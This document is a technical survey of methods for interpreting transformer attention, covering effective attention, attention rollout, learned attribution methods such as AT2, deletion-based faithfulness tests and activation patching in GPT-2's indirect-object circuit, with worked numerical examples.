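Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They subtract from $a$ its projection onto the space of directions $\tilde a$ with $\tilde a\,T = 0$, and call the remainder effective attention. In 128-token passages from Wikipedia, they found that BERT's effective attention differed noticeably from its ordinary attention. The strong attention to separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared, which fits the idea that these tokens are sinks.

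However, effective attention is hard to read as a set of shares, because its entries can be negative and may not sum to one. For both rows in the first example, it is (0.143, 0.286, 0.429), which sums to 0.857. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) propose "efficient attention", which keeps the sum at one and turns both rows into equal weights of one third. They say they have proved that efficient attention never contains a negative weight, but with values 1, 2 and 3, the row (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) becomes (0.821, 0.333, −0.154).

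### Whether the head could produce the alternative

A head's possible attention weights are limited because they have to come from its queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that Brunner and colleagues didn't account for this limit. If keys have 64 entries, the table of attention scores for a whole text has a rank of at most 64, so every row is a combination of the same 64 or fewer basic rows. The head can't produce alternative weights that need a table of higher rank.

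To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB reviews and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative tables of attention weights that left the head's output unchanged, then calculated the scores the head would need to produce each table. Those scores always had a rank above 64, so the head couldn't have produced any of the tables.

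This weakens the claim that the head could really produce the alternatives, but it doesn't prove that the weights are unique. Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their alternatives at random, and random tables tend to have a high rank. They accept that the weights may still not be unique. In the small example, the head can easily produce both rows. With one-entry keys of 0, 1 and 0, a query of 1.10 produces (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and a query of −0.69 produces (0.4, 0.2, 0.4).

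That example is unusually symmetrical. In a typical head, with the keys and values fixed, only the 64 entries of the query can vary, and the 64 numbers in the head's output must stay the same. With as many equations as unknowns, there may be an isolated alternative, but usually not a continuous range of them. A head with more entries in its keys than in its values would have more unknowns than equations, so it could have such a range. Exact equality is also stricter than what Jain and Wallace required, which was only that predictions stay within 0.01 of the original.

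Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend shorter keys, which make alternative attention weights harder to produce. In their IMDB model, shortening the keys from 64 entries to one raised accuracy from 0.803 to 0.884. A head with one-entry keys can make only crude choices about where to attend, so this result, like the equal-weights test, suggests that classifying film reviews doesn't need precise attention. It is weak evidence about tasks where a model has to find one particular word.

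### Shifting attention in generative models

Most of the early experiments used classifiers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether models that generate text would make better use of earlier context if they attended more to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation). They added a constant of up to 2 to each function token's attention score before the softmax, in every layer and head.

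| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | Better by 1.6 points on average at 10–30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40–90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 points |

This null result includes a check that attention moved. With the largest constant, the average weight on function tokens rose by 16% in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). Dangal and Shakya made this check only for tokens five positions back, but the most important null results are at 40 to 90 positions. An attention sink could have absorbed the extra attention at those distances. Neither result is firm, because each LLaMA model had only two seeds.

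The shift is also smaller than expected. Adding 2 to a score multiplies $e^{s}$ by 7.4, which alone should raise function tokens' share of a head's attention from, for example, 30% to 76%. Later layers may have counteracted the change, or averaging may obscure large differences between heads. A rise of 16–24% is a mild intervention, so its failure is only moderate evidence against a causal role for attention.

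Dangal and Shakya also tested retrieval, using texts that each stated four facts about invented names. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name above the other three in 84.0% of trials, and LLaMA-1B did so in 58.5%. LLaMA's average attention also fell more steeply (by 89.7% between 5 and 80 tokens, against 81.7% for OPT). These results fit the idea that falling attention limits retrieval, although Dangal and Shakya say they contradict it.

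A better argument from the same data is that retrieval improved with distance in both OPT (from 36.0% at 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80) and LLaMA-1B (from 35.5% to 58.5%), even though attention fell. But the gaps between the facts grew too, which may have made the names easier to tell apart. GPT-2 didn't improve, but at every distance it scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so its results are weak evidence either way.

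Another way to look for a link is to compare attention in successes and failures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why models sometimes say a word after an instruction not to say it. It measured attention at the moment of decision, in cases where the forbidden word was a very likely answer. The word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These averages cover all heads, so opposite changes in different heads could cancel out, as they would for the concordance and discordance heads that Kamath and colleagues found for "banana".

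### When extra attention changes the answer

Other recent work does find that shifting a model's attention changes its behaviour. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) raise the share of attention on user-chosen parts of a prompt, adding only as much to the attention scores as is needed to reach a target share. They report that models of various sizes then follow instructions better across a range of tasks.

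*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares this with two other methods. PASTA reduces the weights on everything except the instruction, but only in selected heads. InstABoost adds a fixed amount to the scores of the instruction's tokens in all heads. Dangal and Shakya applied the same operation to function tokens, so the type of intervention can't explain the different results.

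The content at the chosen positions differs, as do the models and tasks. The vectors at "Answer in French" hold information that directly determines whether a model follows that instruction. A comma's vectors may hold useful context, but no particular instruction that more attention would strengthen. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains that a position's direct contribution to an output token depends on both its attention weight and how well its value aligns with that token. A larger weight therefore won't help if the value contributes almost nothing in the relevant direction.

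The same paper examines a prompt where a user's instruction conflicts with a higher-priority system instruction and the model obeys the user. Attention was concentrated on the user's instruction, particularly in later layers, so in this case the attention pattern did match the failure.

Successful steering proves that attention can affect the output, but not that ordinary weights rank tokens by their influence. Suppose a model ignores an instruction that receives 5% of its attention, then obeys when a researcher raises this to 30%. This shows that the instruction can influence the answer through attention, but it gives no reason to think that a word with 10% of the attention in the unaltered model had twice the instruction's influence.

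The strongest evidence that attention has a causal role comes from interventions on particular heads and features. When Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features inside the QK circuits of chosen heads, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally". *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) describes attention steering as controlling what the model attends to, in contrast to methods that change its hidden states. But changing attention in one layer also changes the hidden states in the next, so the final effect is never due to attention alone.

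### Three separate claims

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The head looked at this token | The attention weight |
| The head moved information from this token | The weight together with what the OV circuit copies |
| That information changed the output | An experiment that removes or replaces it and reruns the model |

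Two sets of attention weights can produce the same output even though the model's answer depends on a particular token in only one case. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with values 1, 2 and 3, and later layers produce "yes" whenever the head's output exceeds 1.5. Weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2, so the answer is "yes" in both cases. The middle token has the largest weight in the first case and contributes 1.2 of the output. In the second, it has the smallest weight and contributes 0.4. Removing its contribution leaves 0.8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so the answer changes only in the first.

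This is a good reason to reject Jain and Wallace's second premise as they stated it. Two sets of weights can give the same prediction through different computations, in which different tokens matter. Effective attention is the same for both sets, so it would not show the difference. This objection doesn't affect their first result, that a large weight doesn't reliably identify the word whose removal would change the prediction.

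The attention weight alone is not enough to support the second claim, because value vectors differ in length and direction and a token's vector may hold information from other words. For example, heads attended from "Ivory" to "a" because an earlier head had put Zambian features in the vector for "a". Measures that include the length of the copied vector or follow attention through several layers address parts of this problem. Testing the third claim requires ablation or patching, because other heads may supply the same information or later layers may ignore it.

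When Hoover and colleagues masked "escape", the attention view showed that head 3 of layer 5 attended from the masked position to the preceding "to". A corpus search on the head's output gives some evidence about what the head copied from "to". To say that BERT predicted a verb because of this attention, a researcher would have to block it and check whether the verbs disappear from BERT's predictions.

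## Measuring influence with more than raw attention weights

Deleting a word and rerunning the model shows how much the answer depends on that word, but testing every word in a 1,000-word document takes 1,000 reruns. The model already computes attention weights when it produces the answer, so using them takes almost no extra computation. Several methods are designed to estimate influence better by combining these weights with some of the information they leave out.

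### The size of what a head carries

The simplest correction multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head copies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Write $f(x_j)$ for a token's value vector after the output projection. The token's contribution to the head's output then has the length:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert = A_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

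Take the weights from the three-token example and let the transformed values have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 1.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| Second | 0.245 | 2 | 0.490 |
| Third | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 |

The first token drops from first place to last, as an attention sink with a short value vector would.

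Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia extracts. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For the separator token, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be short where the weight was high. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Correcting for length therefore matters most for separators and punctuation, which clutter attention views.

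It also found that rare words had longer transformed vectors than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), while the weights hardly varied with frequency (0.06). BERT seems to limit the contribution of common words like "the" by giving them shorter vectors rather than lower weights. In a German–English translation model, the products matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights alone did.

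Measuring a token's contribution by the length of its vector ignores direction. If two tokens contribute (0.49, 0) and (−0.49, 0), each gets a score of 0.49, although they cancel each other out. The measure also covers only one head in one layer, so it can't show which words of the original text a vector in layer 8 represents.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, follows attention back through the layers to the input. It averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream carrying each position's own vector forward. It then multiplies the layers together:

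$$\hat A^{l} = 0.5\,A^{l} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^{L} \hat A^{L-1} \cdots \hat A^{1}$$

Each row of $R$ gives the share of each input token in one final position. Consider a GPT-style model with two layers and three tokens. In layer 2, the third token's attention weights on the three tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which become 0.05, 0.4 and 0.55 after mixing. The table shows the rows needed, after mixing.

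| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1, from token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, from token 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Layer 1, from token 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, from token 3 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

To find the first token's share, multiply the two steps along each route and add up the routes, a sum that *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) also writes out for one BERT token:

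$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.55 \times 0.1 = 0.265$$

The second token gets 0.295 and the third 0.44. In layer 2 alone, the second token had eight times the first token's weight. Rollout gives the first two tokens almost equal weight because the second attended heavily to the first in layer 1.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from each input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the three tokens get 0.55, 0.50 and 0.55, so attention flow separates them less sharply. It is also far slower than rollout on long texts, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

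They tested both on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb must agree with "key" rather than "cabinets". For each input token, they measured how much the correct answer's probability changed when they replaced the token with an "unknown" marker. They also calculated gradients, and repeated the gradient comparison on DistilBERT with film-review sentences. The table gives average rank correlations for the final layer.

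| | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb model, replacing tokens | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb model, gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The impressive result in the first row did not hold in the last, where the model was pretrained and the task less tidy. There, rollout hardly improved on raw attention, and both were close to useless.

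Rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, averages the heads together, and assumes that attention accounts for exactly half of each new vector. Abnar and Zuidema point out that it is also biased towards early tokens in GPT-style models. If every token in the example spread its attention evenly over the positions it can see, rollout would give the first token 0.32 and the second 0.24.

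Sinks make this much worse. Suppose every later position gives the first token 80% of its attention, roughly the average that Barbero and colleagues measured on a prompt in Llama 405B. After mixing, each layer hands 40% to the first token, so after $L$ layers its share is:

$$1 - 0.6^{L}$$

The sink's share of the weight is 92% after five layers and 99.4% after ten, so rollout on such a model mostly shows the sink. Abnar and Zuidema suggest building the graph from the effective attention of Brunner and colleagues instead, which should remove some of the sink's weight.

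Rollout also gives the same map whichever output is being explained. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this by combining relevance scores and gradients for each head and removing negative contributions, so the map for the output "positive" can differ from the map for "negative". The paper also notes that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout only with raw attention and attention flow, without a benchmark whose important words were chosen independently of the model.

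### Following credit back from the answer

Newer methods start from the model's prediction and divide the credit for it among the components that produced it. Ferrando and Voita (2024) developed one called information flow routes. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes it as working backwards through the residual stream and assigning credit by the size of what each component added. Unlike rollout, it therefore accounts for the copied vectors and the feed-forward layers. Its scores have no sign, so a component that makes the answer less likely can look the same as one that makes it more likely. It also follows only the value path, so it shows what heads copied but not why they attended where they did.

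The prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" shows why the missing path matters. GPT-2 should continue it with "Alice". Earlier research on this task found that some heads detect the repeated "Bob" and that their output steers later heads away from Bob's name. The second "Bob" therefore influences the answer mainly by changing where later heads attend.

UNPACK, a method proposed by Chen and colleagues, traces a prediction back to the input tokens. It first measures how much each component raises or lowers the score of the predicted token. For a head, it divides that credit among the attended positions according to how much each one's weighted value contributed. At each position, it passes the credit to the earlier components that raised the attention score there. It repeats this process until all the credit reaches the input tokens. A fuller version splits the credit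 equally among the query, key and value paths. UNPACK links many attention scores into routes from the input to the answer, whereas QK attribution explains a single score. It needs only one run of the model.

In GPT-2, the correct name received the most credit in 97% of 100 sentences like the one about Alice. A method that just searched the text for the answer would do as well, so this result proves little. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the two mentions of "Bob", and only the first kept strong credit. This difference disappeared in control sentences with three different names. The contrast appeared in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is good evidence that UNPACK picks up the detection of repeated names.

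The evidence still comes from one kind of sentence, for which the model's mechanism is well understood. The basic version also divides credit among positions by attention weight alone after the first step back from the answer, so an attention sink could again get too much credit.

### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging treats every head as equally informative. AT2, a method from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns a coefficient for each head instead. For a source $s$, such as a word or sentence in a document, let $a_{lh}(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives it, added up over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the answer. The source's score is:

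$$\tau(s) = \sum_l \sum_h \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

Suppose one head gives two sentences 0.6 and 0.2 of its attention, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. The second sentence has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.35. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 0.9 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the first sentence has the higher score, 0.55 against 0.25.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients using ablation. For each of 2,000 training examples, they removed a random subset of the tokens, half on average, by blocking all attention to them, and recorded the probability of the model's original answer. They did this 32 times per example, for about 64,000 runs in total. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the log-odds of the recorded probabilities.

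One test passage describes an American football game, and the question is how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. Phi-3.5-mini answered 21 yards and listed his three field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 of layer 19 attended to exactly these numbers, while some other heads attended to unrelated words. Average attention scored a seemingly arbitrary token highest, but AT2 identified the relevant tokens.

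Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with average attention, gradients and a method that fits a new linear model for each answer, using 32 to 256 ablations. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 400 examples from each of four datasets of news summaries and document questions. AT2 beat average attention and gradients throughout and performed about as well as the per-answer method did with many ablations. It worked almost equally well after training on a general set of instructions, which suggests that the useful heads are much the same across tasks.

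Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one run of the model, even if it has to recompute the attention weights. The per-answer method needs at least 32 runs for similar quality, so after about 2,000 answers AT2 has saved as much computation as its training used. The project's page on PyPI, the Python package index, offers trained coefficients for a few popular models, so users of those models can skip the training.

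AT2 scores can also help select which passages to give a model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two passages, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and asked the model again. Its answers improved more than when they selected passages using average attention or 32 ablations.

A large coefficient shows that a head's attention predicts the effect of removing text, but not that the head causes the effect, since it could attend to the right words while other heads copy them.

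### Influence that passes through the model's own text

A model that reasons in writing may copy a fact from the prompt into its notes and then answer from the notes. Adding up each answer token's direct links to the prompt misses this indirect influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) accounts for it by applying rollout's idea to the sequence of generated tokens. The paper's method, CAGE, takes scores from any attribution method, sets negative ones to zero and scales the influences on each generated token to sum to one. It then multiplies these influences along every path back to the prompt.

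Suppose an answer draws 0.2 of its influence from prompt sentence A and 0.8 from an earlier note. The note draws 0.1 of its influence from A and 0.9 from sentence B. A's total influence on the answer is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and B's is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A method that counts only direct links would find A but miss B.

Walker and Ewetz report average improvements of up to 40% over direct links in tests with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They didn't compare CAGE with AT2. Setting negative scores to zero keeps the totals stable but hides any part of the prompt that made the answer less likely.

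### Citing an answer with one head

When an answer repeats words from a document, a single attention head may be enough to find its source. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a head using 1,000 questions whose contexts contained a false answer, such as a statement that the Space Needle is in New York. A model that answers "New York" must be using the context rather than recalling a fact.

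AttnAttrib uses a single attention head to rank the sentences in the context. The heads responsible for the answer are found by replacing each head's output with its output on a corrupted version of the question and context. Replacing about ten heads together was enough to cut the average probability of the answer to below 5%. From these heads, AttnAttrib uses the one with the most concentrated attention over the context (in Vicuna-7B, head 30 of layer 18). For each answer token, it takes the sentence where this head's attention peaks, then ranks the sentences by those peaks.

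On HotpotQA questions that need only one passage, AttnAttrib's F1 score was about 20% better than those of the baselines, which included asking the model to cite its source, searching for the sentence most similar to the answer, and using gradients. The comparison didn't include AT2, so it's unclear how much a full set of learned coefficients would improve on one well-chosen head.

But the head can attend to a sentence that the model didn't use. Basu and colleagues also tested contexts in which an unrelated token, such as a dash, replaced the answer, and the models answered from memory. The chosen head still attended strongly to that token. When the researchers increased the attention to that position in the most important layers, the models gave the context's version in 92% of cases. AttnAttrib is therefore good at finding where a document states an answer, which helps a reader check it,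 but it can't show whether the model relied on the document.

### How deletion tests can mislead

Researchers usually score these methods by deleting text. For the top-$k$ drop, they remove the $k$ highest-scoring sources and measure how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the drop is ln 4, or about 1.39. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they remove random sets of sources and check whether the total score of the remaining sources predicts the answer's probability. If sentences A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and 0, the answer should be most likely when A and B remain, less likely when A and C remain, and least likely when B and C remain.

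If a document states the same fact twice, deleting one sentence at a time can make both statements seem unimportant, because removing either one changes little. AT2's training partly avoids this problem because each ablation removes about half of the tokens at once. If a one-token name appears twice in a document, both copies are missing in about a quarter of the ablations.

AT2 also learns to predict the kind of result these tests measure, which gives it an advantage over methods that define influence differently. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that both tests tend to favour methods based on leaving text out. With Llama 3 8B on web-search questions, three such methods had an LDS between 0.80 and 0.83, while TokenShapley scored 0.16. The methods ranked differently on a third measure, particularly in two Qwen models.

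In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a more basic fault in two "soft" deletion tests, which use a word's score as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps each word with that probability and measures how well the model's output is preserved. The comprehensiveness test removes each word with that probability and measures how much the output degrades. A method that gives words high scores overall keeps more words in the first test and removes more in the second, so it can do well in both without identifying the right words. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews.

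| Method | Average words kept | Sufficiency score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Setting each token's values to zero | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat attention by a wide margin simply because they keep almost five times as many words. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

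$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 keep 1.5 of three words on average. Their squares (0.81, 0.16 and 0.04) rank the words in the same order but keep only 1.01 on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the second set becomes the same as the first.

The corrected results are averages over five datasets and a range of values of $\pi$. Higher is better in both tests.

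| Test and model size | Attention | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency, two models of 7–8 billion parameters | 0.493 and 0.461 | 0.427 and 0.365 |
| Sufficiency, 70 billion parameters | 0.619 | 0.510 |
| Comprehensiveness, the same two smaller models | 0.768 and 0.507 | 0.779 and 0.499 |
| Comprehensiveness, 70 billion parameters | 0.416 | 0.377 |

Attention now beats random scores at choosing words to keep, and in the 70-billion-parameter model it had the best sufficiency score of all eight methods. In the smaller models, however, removing the words with the highest attention scores did no more damage than removing random ones. This difference could arise because other words may supply the same information.

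Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with query-key similarity, had the best average comprehensiveness in all three models. Its lead should be treated with some caution because Huang and Chan chose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model by trying several settings on the same measures.

The result also depends on whether the model can recompute its attention patterns after a deletion. Normally it does, so a head can attend to another copy of a missing fact. Huang and Chan also ran the tests with the original patterns frozen, which isolates the effect of losing the content at each position. Several methods then consistently beat attention, which suggests that some heavily attended words contribute little to the output.

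All these tests also give the model damaged text unlike its usual input, so a change in its output may come partly from the damage, not just from the lost information. Softer deletion reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much did this head take from each token? | Weight times vector length | Ignores direction and later layers |
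| Which input tokens could have reached this vector? | Rollout, in small models without strong sinks | Ignores what the heads copy |
| By which route did a token affect the next word? | UNPACK | Tested on one kind of sentence |
| Which parts of a document did many answers depend on? | AT2 | Needs training for each model |
| Which parts of the prompt shaped a long chain of reasoning? | CAGE | Hides negative influence |
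| Where does the document state this answer? | AttnAttrib | Can't tell reading from memory |

Someone with only a few answers to explain can skip AT2, because running 32 or more random ablations for each answer gives similar quality without any training. One more run, with the top-ranked sentence deleted, tests whether the answer depends on that sentence. If the answer doesn't change, it may have come from the model's training or from elsewhere in the document.

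## Testing a head's role by changing it

A researcher tests a head by changing it and rerunning the model. Deleting a sentence from a document can show that an answer depends on that sentence, but not which heads carried the information.

To test a guess formed from a viewer, a researcher first has to turn it into a prediction that could fail. "This head attends to names" only describes the attention pattern the viewer shows. A testable version is "This head copies the name it attends to, so replacing its output will lower that name's score compared with other names." The researcher can then replace the head's output and measure the name's relative score, which would count against the guess if it didn't fall.

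### Three ways to remove a head

Suppose a head writes 6 in some direction when the repeated name in a sentence is John and 4 when it is Mary (invented numbers). Ablation replaces this output with something else:

- Zero ablation writes 0.
- Mean ablation writes the head's average over a reference set of texts, here 5.
- Resampling ablation writes the head's output from another text, here 4 or 6.

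Zero ablation removes both the information about the name and a constant 5 that later layers may rely on. If the model then does worse, removing either one could be the cause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports noisy results from zero ablation in GPT-2 and uses average activations instead.

Mean ablation keeps any information that is the same throughout the reference set, so the choice of set matters. Wang's team studied sentences in which one name appears twice. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over the original sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated.

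An average can also be a value the head never produces, like the 5 here. Resampling uses real outputs, but a single draw may contain the same information as the original, so the researcher should average over many draws. All three methods test whether the model depends on the head for the chosen texts, but they don't identify which of the head's behaviours it depends on.

### Patching between two prompts

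Activation patching is more specific. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes it as saving activations from one prompt and inserting them while the model runs on another. The two prompts should differ only in the property under study.

Take the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, for which the answer is "John". The usual measure is the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. These numbers are invented:

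| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean prompt | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 12.0 | 15.0 | −3.0 |
| Corrupted prompt with one head's clean output | 12.9 | 14.1 | −1.2 |

The share of the logit difference that the patch restores is:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-1.2 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = 0.30$$

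"John" still scores higher, so a test that counted only right answers would miss the head's effect. Probabilities can also be misleading. If the two names are the only possible outputs, this patch raises the probability of "Mary" from 5% to 23%. A second head that adds the same 1.8 to the difference would then raise it from 23% to 65%, and would look more than twice as important.

The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that simply breaks the model might give both names a logit of 10. The difference would then be 0, which the formula would count as 50% restored. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the separate logits. Here, the logit of "Mary" would have fallen from 12 to 10, which would suggest that the patch hadn't restored the answer.

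Patching clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones are necessary. The two tests can disagree about the same head:

| How heads A and B produce the answer | Restore A alone | Corrupt A alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model needs both | No effect | Answer breaks |
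| Either is enough | Answer returns | No effect |

Induction resembles the first row, because the later head depends on a previous-token head, while redundant heads resemble the second row. Running both tests takes little compute and avoids missing half of the heads.

A sufficient component isn't necessarily where the work happens. Restoring a late head's output also restores everything that earlier heads contributed to it.

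Patching can't find components that do the same thing on both prompts. In the example, it would miss a head that signals "the next word is a name". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several corrupted prompts, since each reveals a different part of the computation.

### Changing where a head looks but not what it copies

Replacing a head's whole output changes its attention and its copied content together. To separate them, a researcher can insert only the attention pattern from another prompt and compute the values from the current one:

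$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}^{\text{other}}\, W_O W_V\, x_j^{\text{current}}$$

One experiment replaces a head's attention pattern on one prompt with its pattern from another, while keeping the values unchanged. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions. If the model's answer changes, where the head attends affects the answer. The reverse experiment keeps the pattern and replaces the values.

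This would settle the question that exBERT left open about the nurse and the doctor. A researcher could insert every attention pattern from the "doctor" sentence into the run on the "nurse" sentence. If GPT-2 still gave "her" a much higher probability than the masculine pronoun, the difference must come mainly from what the heads copy or from the feed-forward layers.

Another option is to make a head attend equally to every position available to it. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does this to random groups of heads to test whether they help a model recover from corrupted text. In the three-token example, equal attention changes the output from (0.755, 0.335) to (0.667, 0.667). The paper calls this mean ablation, but the average is taken over positions in one text, not over a reference set.

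Replacing a head's attention pattern with equal attention can make the head add new information. A head with 98% of its attention on a sink adds almost nothing, but with equal attention it would start copying from every token. Any damage could come from this new information rather than the loss of the old pattern.

Dangal and Shakya's shift towards function words also changed only attention, but it did so in all heads at once, so it couldn't test any single head's role.

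### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known use of these methods is Wang and colleagues' study of how the smallest GPT-2 model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56. Wang and colleagues explain this behavior using 26 heads in seven groups.

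They worked backwards from the answer using path patching, which replaces activations only along chosen routes. For example, it can change what a head sends directly to the output without changing what other heads receive from it. They found three heads that directly pushed the output towards "Mary". On average, these heads gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention from the last position.

That pattern suggested the heads copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of individual names through the heads' value and output matrices, as if each head attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

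They then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary". Using path patching into the name movers' queries, they found four earlier heads, which attend mostly to the second "John". Replacing what these four heads sent to those queries made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Even earlier heads detect that "John" is repeated. Some of these are induction heads, which here signal the repetition rather than continue a sequence.

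GPT-2 kept 87% of the logit difference when every head outside the circuit was mean-ablated. A smaller circuit did about as well, so this result doesn't show that the circuit includes every relevant head. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the logit difference falls equally in both. For some sets of heads, the gap between the two reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

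The circuit did lead to a useful prediction. If GPT-2 rejects repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should make it wrongly choose "John" more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 prefer "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead gave 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the increase.

Wang and colleagues thought that the early heads passed on the position of the first "John", but later experiments with sparse autoencoders suggest that they passed on whether the repeated name came before or after "and". Replacing the names and shifting their positions did little damage as long as this order stayed the same, but changing "and" to "alongside" did much more.

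GPT-2's success rate also depends on how answers are scored. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on the same kind of sentence. If the paper counts an answer as correct only when the right name scores higher than every other token, rather than just one other name, that stricter test could explain the gap.

### Why removing an important head may change little

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over. This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a removed part.

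Suppose head A contributes 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.5, and a later head B contributes 0.2. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal run | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| A removed | 0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| A removed, B frozen | 0 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

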